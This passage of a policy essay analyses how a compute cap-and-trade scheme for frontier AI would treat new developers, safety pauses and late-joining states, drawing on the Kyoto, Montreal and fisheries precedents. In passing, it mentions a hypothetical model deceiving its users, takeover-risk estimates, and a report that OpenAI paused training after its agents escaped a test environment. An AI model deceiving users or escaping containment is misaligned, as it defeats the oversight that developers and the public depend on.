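Applying the limit only to frontier companies, those with the most advanced models, would remove this obstacle. Dean and Larsen discuss how to define such a group in an appendix. A newcomer could use all its compute for research until it caught up, and would then have to cut research to 15 per cent of its compute. A company might deliberately stay just behind the frontier to avoid a sudden cut, so the limit should tighten gradually as a company approaches the frontier.

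A limit on shares does not cap total compute. If every company doubles its number of chips, capabilities research can double too, and each new company adds to the total.

### When a developer wants to stop

Suppose a developer earns $400 million a year from its models and has running costs of $350 million. It receives free permits worth $120 million and uses all of them. The table shows its yearly gain in millions of dollars.

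| | Carries on | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its permits after stopping | 50 | 120 |
| Developer forfeits its permits by stopping | 50 | 0 |

The developer would earn only $50 million by using its permits, while other developers would pay $120 million for them. It therefore does better to stop and sell the permits if it can keep them after stopping, but it will carry on if stopping means forfeiting them. The forfeiture rule thus subsidizes continued operation, the same subsidy that kept old power plants open.

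The subsidy is more worrying for AI, because a developer may want to stop for safety reasons. Suppose tests suggest that a company's newest model is trying to deceive its users, and the company wants to halt work for a year to find out why. Under a forfeiture rule, pausing would cost it $50 million, and much more if it also lost its allocation for later years.

Updating has a similar effect. If the allocation follows a two-year average, the developer still receives its full allocation in the year of the pause and can sell it for $120 million. But it loses half of its permits in each of the next two years, worth $120 million in total. Without discounting, the pause earns nothing overall, compared with $50 million for carrying on. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the pause earns about $16 million, which is still less than carrying on.

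What a developer loses by pausing also depends on what the permits cover. If they cover training runs, a halt in training looks like closure. If they cover chips, the developer keeps its permits as long as it keeps the chips, which it can use to serve customers. AI Futures Project proposes something like this as a stopgap, in which companies would still have revenue because they would put all their compute into running existing models for outside customers. It warns that companies might use the time to stockpile training data and that human researchers would go on finding ways to run models more cheaply. If permits cover running models, a developer can pause training without losing any, but it loses permits if it withdraws a dangerous model from customers.

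Letting the developer keep its permits creates a different problem, because it can sell them to a competitor that then uses the compute. A carbon regulator need not worry about such a sale, since total emissions stay at the cap. Under a compute cap, a pause followed by a sale makes the world safer only if the buyer is more careful than the seller, and a company that paused because it was worried is probably more careful than most.

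The regulator could let the developer deposit its permits during the pause and use them later, and could count the pause as normal activity when allocating future permits. The developer would have to use the saved permits gradually, or it could save up for one enormous training run. AI Futures Project describes a similar danger on a larger scale, in which the collapse of an international agreement could release compute that it had held back and enable very fast progress.

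Alternatively, the regulator could buy the permits back at a discount and cancel them. If it paid half their value, the developer in the example would receive $60 million, slightly more than it would earn by continuing to operate, and total compute use would also fall.

Both solutions can be abused. A developer with too few customers could call its shutdown a safety pause, much as an owner could keep an idle steelworks officially open. A regulator could limit this by defining the valid reasons for a pause in advance. IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research, and incentives for companies that exceed them to move resources into other work. A developer that stops at such a threshold would have a much better claim to keep its permits than one that stops because sales are poor.

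### A free reserve, an auction or an exemption

A reserve of free permits is the closest equivalent to what the EU did for new plants, but a training run would take up a much larger share of any likely compute cap than a power station does of Europe's emissions. Bornstein and Bedi put the compute needed for the most advanced models at close to 10²⁷ FLOP. If a government capped training at ten such runs a year, or 10²⁸ FLOP, an EU-style reserve of 5 per cent would hold 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for half a run. Five applicants sharing the reserve equally would each get a tenth of what they need, while giving it all to one would require the government to choose which developer to favour.

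The regulator would also lack a good benchmark, because nobody has a standard measure of how much useful AI a FLOP should produce. If the regulator relied on applicants' plans, applicants would exaggerate them, as owners of new plants had reason to do in Germany. If it gave companies permits for each chip they bought, they would buy too many.

An auction avoids these problems, and it also deals correctly with developers that stop. The developer in the earlier example would not pay $120 million for permits that bring in $50 million, so it would leave them to someone else. If it had already bought them, it could sell them without any special rule. The main danger is that a few large incumbents would hoard permits. To prevent this, the government could hold frequent auctions, as the EPA did for sulphur dioxide, and limit the share of permits that one company may hold. With a limit of 20 per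 cent, at least five companies would have to hold permits for all of them to be used.

However, the highest bidder may not be the safest user, because a developer that spends nothing on safety has lower costs and can bid more. Christoph's adjustment for safeguards is meant to correct this, but both it and Bornstein and Bedi's assistance factor give the regulator discretion, which a government could use to punish a company it disliked. AI Futures Project points out that a limit on how companies use compute applies to all frontier companies equally and leaves less room for favouritism.

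An exemption for small developers costs the government little and needs no application. It works well for universities and start-ups that are far from the frontier, but it does not help a newcomer that wants to catch up, because that company has to buy permits as soon as it becomes a serious competitor. If a developer that crosses the threshold must pay for all its compute, its bill also jumps sharply at that point. At $1 million per unit and a threshold of 100 units, a developer that uses 99 units pays nothing, while one that uses 101 pays $101 million. Charging only for compute above the threshold would reduce the larger bill to $1 million.

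A threshold can become outdated as well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft relied on the belief that progress comes mainly from larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, and argued that recent events had undermined this belief. If developers can improve a model as much in other ways, an exemption for small pretraining runs might cover models that the cap was meant to restrain.

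For developers, an auction combined with a low exemption therefore looks better than a free reserve. If the worry is that small companies cannot raise the money, the government could let them pay in instalments or guarantee their loans, as it could for new power plants.

### Companies that split up to count as new

The EU's emissions trading system treated each new plant as a new entrant. If a compute cap did the same for each new data centre, the largest developers would collect most of the free permits, since they build the most data centres. If it instead treated each new company as a new entrant, they could set up new companies to qualify.

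If every company's first 100 units were exempt and each further unit cost $1 million, a developer that used 1,000 units would pay for 900 of them, or $900 million. If it split into ten companies that used 100 units each, it would pay nothing. A reserve that gave each new company 20 free permits would give each subsidiary permits worth another $20 million.

A developer can split into subsidiaries most easily where the permits cover chips or running models, because ten subsidiaries can serve ten groups of customers with copies of the same model. Training is harder to divide, because ten small models do not add up to one large one. But the subsidiaries could work in sequence, with one generating the data, another training the base model and a third improving it. Christoph lists splitting workloads to stay below thresholds as one of the main design problems.

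The best protection is to count all companies under common control, and any that share a model or its training data, as one developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue more generally in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Such rules are harder to escape by dividing a project into smaller models, but they depend more on how "developer" is defined.

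Even a common ownership rule misses some cases. AI Futures Project describes how a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data and send it back, and proposes forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data from outside. Dean and Larsen list using external compute and labelling capabilities research as something else among the main ways to cheat on the disclosures they propose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities research, because counting too little is the more dangerous mistake.

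All these rules depend on auditors knowing about the compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. The LessWrong forum post *cap and trade question* predicts that developers shut out by Plan A's permits will inevitably form secret laboratories. A commenter replies that a higher price makes this more tempting but not inevitable, and that some developers will give up instead. That seems right, but the added temptation is still a reason not to make entry needlessly difficult.

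Restricting resale would stop people from founding companies just to collect free permits and sell them. But a newcomer that cannot sell its permits loses their value if it stops, just like an incumbent that has to forfeit them, so it has a reason to continue even if it discovers that its model is dangerous. If permits are auctioned, the regulator does not have to choose between these two problems.

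### Whether the number of developers affects the risk

A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whoever emits it, so a carbon regulator can leave the number of plants to the market. But the danger from a unit of compute may depend on who uses it and how many other developers are competing. If so, a rule that attracts new developers changes the risk even when the cap fixes total compute.

People who worry about AI developers racing each other want there to be few of them. A company that expects a rival to release a better model next month has less time to test its own, and each additional rival makes such a release more likely. Voluntary agreements to hold back are also harder to maintain in a larger group. AI Futures Project calls these agreements very fragile, because a single company that breaks one could send all the others back to racing.

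More developers also mean more places where something can go wrong. In an illustration by AI Futures Project, three frontier companies may each have about a 1 per cent risk per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If these risks were independent and lasted 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42 per cent for three companies and about 66 per cent for six.

This calculation assumes that a company's risk does not depend on its size. Under a compute cap, six companies would have on average half as much compute each as three. If that also halved each company's monthly risk to 0.5 per cent, the combined risk would again be about 42 per cent. If danger comes mainly from the largest single training run, dividing the compute among more companies could reduce the combined risk. The case for few developers is therefore weaker under a cap than without one, and it depends on how risk grows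 with the size of a run, which nobody knows.

People who fear concentration worry about what a small group could do with very powerful AI. Bornstein and Bedi ask who could check a company whose aims diverged from the public's once it had AI as capable as humans. Growiec and colleagues expect the market to favour a few firms anyway, because training is expensive and a finished model is easy to copy onto more chips. A cap that gave incumbents permits in proportion to their past use would also give that advantage legal protection. Auctioning the permits would capture some of the profit for the public, but Growiec and colleagues note that under Plan A a narrow group would still own the chips.

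Plan A describes irreversible concentration of power and extinction as the two likely outcomes of the present race, and it tries to address both. To avoid concentrating power, it would have dozens of companies catch up. It would also set a ceiling on how capable any model may be, which governments would raise step by step, so a newcomer could reach the ceiling but not exceed it. This makes sense if inspectors can enforce the ceiling, but if they cannot, the plan would have created dozens of competitors with a reason to break it.

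How developers use their compute may matter as much as how many developers there are. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose compute a regulator can move between customers, safety research and capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51 per cent. These figures depend on assumed probabilities, and the model has only one developer, so it cannot show whether competition would undo the gain.

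A regulator can choose between a reserve and an auction without settling this dispute. A free reserve subsidizes companies that become frontier developers, which is hard to justify while nobody knows whether more of them would make AI safer. Free permits that incumbents lose only if they close subsidize existing developers for staying. An auction subsidizes neither entry nor staying, and a limit on how many permits one company may hold lets the government require more competitors later if concentration turns out to be the greater danger.

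American competition law makes it risky for AI developers to agree among themselves to slow down. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to do so. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the case centres on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down and the leaders of the other companies publicly agreed. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that work on safety need not wait for an exemption or a law.

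According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers suing the four companies do not object to them asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A compute cap set by law would therefore differ from the private agreement the subscribers allege. But if the cap gave the four companies free permits based on past compute use, new companies could find it harder to compete for those subscribers.

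A company can still pause training on its own. About a week after the suit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Under a permit system that adjusted free allocations to each company's recent training, OpenAI would have risked losing some of its future permits by pausing.

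## States that join a compute cap late

As of early December 2026, no compute cap was in force and no states had agreed to create one. States that agreed to a cap would have to divide it among themselves before any of them could give or sell permits to developers. A state's quota is the number of permits it may issue each year.

States with large AI industries would probably want quotas proportional to their past compute use, which is grandfathering applied to countries. A carbon regulator does not need to worry much about who receives a fixed number of free allowances, because the choice does not change which plants run. But governments would care a lot about their quotas, because permits are worth money, and a state that dislikes its quota can refuse to join.

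### Three kinds of newcomer state

Some newcomers would be founding members with little past compute. In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) finds that Kyrgyzstan could produce compute more cheaply than any of the other 84 countries in his model. But it has only 5 MW of data centre capacity, so an allocation based on past use would give it almost nothing. As a founding member, it could at least bargain over the rules before signing.

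When a state joins late, the founding states have already divided the cap among themselves. If the new member has been running 50 units of compute outside the cap and receives 50 new permits, world compute use stays the same, and those 50 units now come under the rules. If it has no compute and receives 50 new permits, the cap rises by 50 and world compute use can rise with it. The founders can avoid raising the cap only by giving up some of their own permits or by having kept some in reserve.

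The third kind is a member whose industry grows after the base period. Lokshin reports that Armenia is installing 50,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, as part of a $4 billion investment. If the base period ended before those chips arrived, their owners would have to buy permits abroad. They could still compete, for the same reason that a new power plant can while buying its allowances. But at $1 million per permit, an industry that needs 100 permits would send $100 million out of the country every year.

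Quotas based on past use would be very uneven. High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people but 77 per cent of its colocation capacity, which is data centre space that operators rent to other companies. Quotas in proportion to this capacity would give them about 17 times as much per head as everyone else. Colocation is only a rough guide to AI compute, because the largest AI companies also build their own data centres. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers they had identified, and China 15 per cent, but their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total.

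### Past use, a reserve or equal shares per head

Suppose three blocs agree on a cap of 1,000 permits a year. Bloc A has 75 per cent of past use and 4 per cent of the population, bloc B has 15 per cent of past use and 17 per cent of the population, and bloc C has 10 per cent and 79 per cent. The example is hypothetical, but A and B roughly resemble the United States and China.

| Rule | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
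|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 750 | 150 | 100 |
| Past use with a 5 per cent reserve, all of it claimed by C | 712.5 | 142.5 | 145 |
| Equal shares per head | 40 | 170 | 790 |
| Ten-year shift, after one year | 679 | 152 | 169 |
| Ten-year shift, after five years | 395 | 160 | 445 |
| Ten-year shift, after ten years | 40 | 170 | 790 |

In the last three rows, each bloc moves in equal yearly steps from its share of past use to its share of the population. After one year, C already has more than the whole reserve would give it. A reserve of the size the EU used for new plants would therefore do little for a bloc with most of the world's people.

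Bloc B gets between 142.5 and 170 permits under every rule. If China's position is similar, it has little to gain or lose from the choice of rule, and the dispute is mainly between the United States and countries with little compute.

If states can sell permits freely, the division of permits need not change who uses the compute. Under equal shares per head, C could keep using 100 units and sell 690 permits, and B could sell 20. Developers in A would buy all 710 for $710 million a year and keep running 750 units. It is hard to imagine a US government agreeing to such a large payment to other countries.

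A gradual shift is easier to accept under a growing cap. If the cap rose by 20 per cent a year, A's quota would increase from 750 permits to about 980 in the fifth year and stay above 750 until the ninth. Emissions caps usually shrink, so climate negotiators have rarely been able to offer incumbents more permits while reducing their share.

### Unused budgets under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol gave most industrialised countries emission budgets for 2008–2012 based on their emissions in 1990. Russia's and Ukraine's budgets let them emit at their 1990 level. Their economies had since collapsed, and in 2008–2012 Russia emitted about a third less than in 1990 and Ukraine less than half as much. They could sell the unused part of their budgets or save it for later periods, although little of it came from deliberate cuts.

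By most estimates, the unused budgets of all countries totalled more than ten billion tonnes, over four times the yearly emissions covered by the EU trading system in 2005. Some governments, including Ukraine's, sold units to Japan and promised to spend the money on cutting emissions, but most of the surplus went unsold.

The parties took back part of the advantage in the Doha Amendment of 2012. If a state's budget for 2013–2020 exceeded eight times its average yearly emissions in 2008–2010, the state lost the excess. Several likely buyers, including the EU and Japan, also declared they would not buy units saved from the first period. The states with a surplus kept their right to sell, but it was worth far less than they had expected.

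Belarus had no emissions budget under the original Kyoto Protocol and tried to join the cap late. In 2006 the parties adopted an amendment that set its target at 92 per cent of its 1990 emissions, although its emissions had already fallen roughly 40 per cent since 1990. Too few states ratified the amendment for it to take effect before the first commitment period ended.

A compute cap could create similar surpluses if compute use was unusually high in its base year. A state whose leading developer went bankrupt after that year would have permits to sell without having limited its own compute use. Under a yearly cap, each permit it sold would allow compute use that would not otherwise have happened.

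### A later start under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrialised countries measured their cuts against consumption in 1986 and had to end most CFC use by 1996. Under Article 5, developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg per person could delay compliance by ten years. Their baseline was the lower of average consumption in 1995–1997 and 0.3 kg per person. They had to freeze consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010.

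A later baseline gives governments a reason to let consumption rise before it is set. The ceiling limited how much they could gain from this. A country of 100 million people that consumed 10,000 tonnes a year could have raised its baseline to at most 30,000 tonnes by consuming more in those three years. CFC consumption in developing countries did rise into the mid-1990s, though growing demand for refrigerators would have raised it anyway.

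The protocol also made it expensive to stay outside by banning trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund that pays developing countries' extra compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member state of the United Nations eventually ratified, and the parties have phased out nearly all the chemicals they set out to eliminate.

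The Montreal Protocol is by far the most successful of the precedents here, and a compute cap could copy its later baseline, per-capita ceiling and fund. But the parties were phasing CFCs out completely and substitutes were available, so a larger baseline gave a country only a few more years of use. A quota under a permanent compute cap might be valuable for decades, so states would fight much harder over it.

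### New members in regional fisheries

The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that cross between national waters and the high seas. Regional bodies set a total catch for each stock and divide it among their members. Under Article 8, only states that join the relevant regional body, or agree to apply its rules, may fish the stocks it manages. States with a real interest in the fishery may join.

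Under Article 11, members deciding on a newcomer's share must consider factors including the condition of the stock, existing fishing patterns, contributions to research and conservation, and the needs of coastal communities and developing states in the region. The article does not rank these factors or combine them in a formula.

Some bodies have used that freedom to offer newcomers very little. In 1999, members of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization resolved that future members should expect few fishing opportunities except in new fisheries, because existing members had already divided most of the managed stocks.

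The commission for southern bluefin tuna instead gave new members quotas without cutting those of its founders. The founders, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, had divided 11,750 tonnes a year among themselves. In the 1990s, South Korean and Taiwanese fleets also caught the fish, outside the commission's rules. When South Korea and Taiwan joined in 2001 and 2002, each received a quota of 1,140 tonnes. This raised the combined quotas by 19 per cent, to 14,030 tonnes, although the stock was badly depleted.

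Boats outside the commission had already been fishing the stock, so fishing increased less than quotas did. But the newcomers got their quotas largely because of what they had caught while outside. A state considering a compute cap could reasonably expect a better offer if it built data centres first.

### The American cap on chip exports

The closest precedent for national compute quotas is the AI Diffusion Framework, issued by the US government in January 2025, which limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, officials would normally have approved exports to close allies without a limit and refused exports to China and other countries under an arms embargo. Every other country was to receive the same allocation for 2025 to 2027, 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed.

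An H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so each country could import roughly 50,000 of them. Armenia's planned GPUs would use up its allocation even if they were no faster than H100s. India had the same allocation, though it has nearly 500 times as many people as Armenia. According to Mondaq, a country could get up to twice the allocation by making security commitments to the United States.

Equal quotas per country have an obvious weakness, since they treat very large and very small countries alike. These quotas were never tested, because in May 2025, after protests from industry and American partners, the US Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework. The department formally rescinded most of the framework only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the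 replacement rule.

The new rule has no country quotas, but companies need licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Malaysia and Brazil are among the developing countries that have attracted the most foreign investment in data centres. How fast their data centre industries can grow now depends partly on American licensing decisions.

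The rule also restricts data centres in any country if they provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units, about 760 H100s. States under a compute cap would also have to decide which country compute counts toward. If chips counted toward the country where they are located, Malaysia could claim a quota for data centres that serve foreign companies. If they counted toward the country where the user is headquartered, most of that quota would go to other countries, even though Malaysia supplied the land and electricity.

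### Whether a quota is worth having

A quota is of little direct use to a country where nobody will pay for data centres. In Lokshin's model of trade in computing services, hardware accounts for about 90 per cent of the cost of compute, and chips cost about the same everywhere. Production costs therefore differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries, even though some have very cheap electricity.

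The cost of finance can easily cancel that advantage. Lokshin compares large cloud companies in rich countries with locally financed operators in developing countries that pay 10 percentage points more for capital. The gap adds about $0.29 to the hourly cost of running a GPU, or about $2,500 a year if the GPU runs all the time. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers.

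Trust matters at least as much. Buyers may worry that the host government will read their data, change its regulations or fall out with their country. When Lokshin adds these concerns to the model, developing countries lose nearly all of their potential exports to rich ones. This may explain why Kyrgyzstan has attracted almost no foreign investment in data centres, while Malaysia, India and Brazil have attracted a great deal with only average costs.

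The value of a quota therefore depends on whether the state may sell it. A permit that the state can sell is worth the market price even if the country has no data centres. If the state must use its permits at home, they are worth something only if a company builds there. Companies might build there if permits were scarce elsewhere. If a permit to run a GPU for a year cost $4,000 elsewhere, a local operator with free permits could pay the extra $2,500 for finance and still have lower costs. But the $2,500 would be a real cost of putting the GPU in a more expensive place, and a state that was allowed to sell the permit could have received $4,000 for it.

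A government might still prefer the data centre because it hopes to build up skills or wants its public services to run on chips inside the country. Those are reasonable aims, but cheap loans and credible data protection laws would probably help more than a larger quota. Lokshin did not model a cap, so his results do not show how far scarce permits would overcome buyers' distrust.

### What the AI proposals offer other states

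*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty without national quotas. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the race towards AI that surpasses humans. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs above a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and require approval for those above about 10²². Groups of more than 16 H100 chips would have to be in monitored facilities (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025).

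A limit per training run avoids much of the newcomer problem, because the same limit applies in every country and nobody needs an allocation. But the halt would still preserve an advantage for incumbents, because American and Chinese companies have already trained many models above the limit and current AI would stay in use. A late joiner could not legally train a comparable model and would have to rely on foreign ones, so access to those models would matter more to it than permits.

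Newcomers would also have little say, because the United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governs the agreement, though it could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a veto so that the council can change the rules quickly. States that join would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stay out would face export controls on chips, and possibly sanctions and visa bans.

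AI Futures Project's Plan A also relies on decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, with other countries taking part in a consortium. Critics objected in July 2026 that the plan has no real procedure for settling disputes between governments. A majority of countries, weighted by bargaining power, would decide which training methods are unsafe.

The critics compare this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedure is meant to keep the stronger side from winning just because it is stronger. They also doubt that the United States and China could agree on any procedure, since neither would want other countries to have the deciding vote. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than none, and that the authors might work out a fuller structure later.

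The objection is stronger for newcomers than for the two leading powers. Under Plan A, the United States and China could each destroy the other's compute, so each would have a reason to listen to the other. A country with a few thousand chips could not make that threat. Its quota would depend on what else it could offer, such as minerals, electricity or a vote in another negotiation.

Christoph would give poorer countries money from permit auctions to pay for auditors, equipment for testing models and other safety work. If 1,000 permits sold each year for $1 million each and these countries got a tenth of the revenue, they would receive $100 million a year. A reserve of 5 per cent of the permits, given out free, would be worth $50 million. If states could not sell permits from the reserve, only those able to build data centres would benefit.

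Money is better suited to countries without an AI industry, and safety inspectors there would help the cap work. But auction revenue normally goes to the government that holds the auction. If each state auctioned its own quota, the states with the largest quotas would collect most of the revenue, and poorer countries would depend on those states choosing to share it. An international auction, or a fixed contribution written into the treaty, would be more reliable.

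### When developers or states leave

Suppose a state has a quota of 100 permits a year, which it sells to two developers that use 60 and 40, and the larger developer moves abroad. If the state keeps its full quota, it can sell the 60 permits to developers elsewhere for $60 million a year. If the other members reclaim those permits, the state loses that income, so it would gain from paying the developer almost $60 million a year to stay. Reclaiming permits would therefore act like a plant closure rule, giving the government a reason to subsidise a company to protect its quota.

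Letting quotas follow developers would be worse. A company could take its 60 permits to whichever country promised the lowest taxes or the weakest supervision, and countries could compete for it as EU states competed for new power plants. The quota should therefore belong to the state, and a developer that moves should have to buy permits in the same market as everyone else.

Selling unused permits does little harm if the cap is safe, because total use cannot exceed it. Saving them is riskier because, as with a developer that pauses, they could all go into one very large training run. If the state saved its 60 spare permits each year for five years, it would have 300, and total use could jump from 1,000 units to 1,300 in the year it released them. Spare permits should therefore expire after a year or two, or states should be allowed to use only a few at a time.

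A state could also sell 90 of its 100 permits, leave the agreement, and keep running 100 units at home. The remaining members would then use 990 units, bringing the total to 1,090, which is 90 more than the cap of 1,000.

The Kyoto Protocol partly guarded against overselling by requiring each state to keep units equal to 90 per cent of its budget or five times its latest yearly emissions, whichever was less. A state could therefore sell only what it was unlikely to need. But it could still withdraw before it had to make up for excess emissions. Canada, whose emissions were far above its budget, did this by giving notice in December 2011 and leaving a year later. Under a compute cap, members could pay a state for its permits only at the end of each year, after inspectors had checked its chips, and could cancel the permits of any state that gave notice.

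### Fair claims and the reward for waiting

States that join late can make a good case for quotas larger than their past use. Many countries have little AI compute because they were poor, and some because the United States refused to sell them chips. Quotas based on past use would permanently entitle the states that imposed an export ban to a larger share. People in countries without an AI industry would also share the risks of a disaster they had no part in causing.

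The cap's founders also need late joiners. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Giving a potential rival a quota could therefore harm the founders much less than leaving it outside the cap.

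But holding permits back for latecomers can encourage states to wait. Suppose a state uses 20 units of compute today and knows it will receive permits equal to its use in the year before it joins. If it waits five years and increases its use to 100 units, it gets 80 more permits, worth $80 million a year at $1 million each. The cap also becomes weaker if the members create these permits on top of the original 1,000.

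Basing allocations on compute in a fixed year before negotiations began would remove the reward for building more before joining, but countries that had no compute then would get nothing. A per-person ceiling, as in the Montreal Protocol, is a better compromise because it limits the gain from waiting without excluding poor countries. The members could set the reserve aside within the cap from the start, publish what each state would get, and reduce that amount for every year a state stays out.

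That last threat would be hard to carry out. As an outsider builds more compute, leaving it out of the cap becomes more dangerous, and it can demand better terms for joining. South Korea and Taiwan were in a similar position over tuna. Controlling the supply of chips would be more effective, because a state that cannot buy chips gains nothing by waiting. The American and Chinese governments could control the supply together as long as most advanced chips come from a few suppliers. This would be much harder if the two countries kept competing for customers.

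### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, the two countries' leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They did not agree to limit AI. In September, industry leaders proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models. Trump refused because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, according to Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026). The executive behind the proposal conceded that the two countries might not be able to agree on a limit that each could verify.

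Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the American side had kept chip export controls out of the preparatory talks, so the policy closest to a compute cap was not up for negotiation.

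US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved when AI is used in major military decisions. In an interview afterwards, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead. The H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, and Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to develop its own chips.

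Meanwhile, China was courting the countries that would be newcomers under a cap. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. In September, Xi offered developing economies a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. If such a network gave them capable models and, eventually, Chinese chips, they would have less reason to join a cap that gave them a small quota, and an American threat to withhold chips would put less pressure on them.
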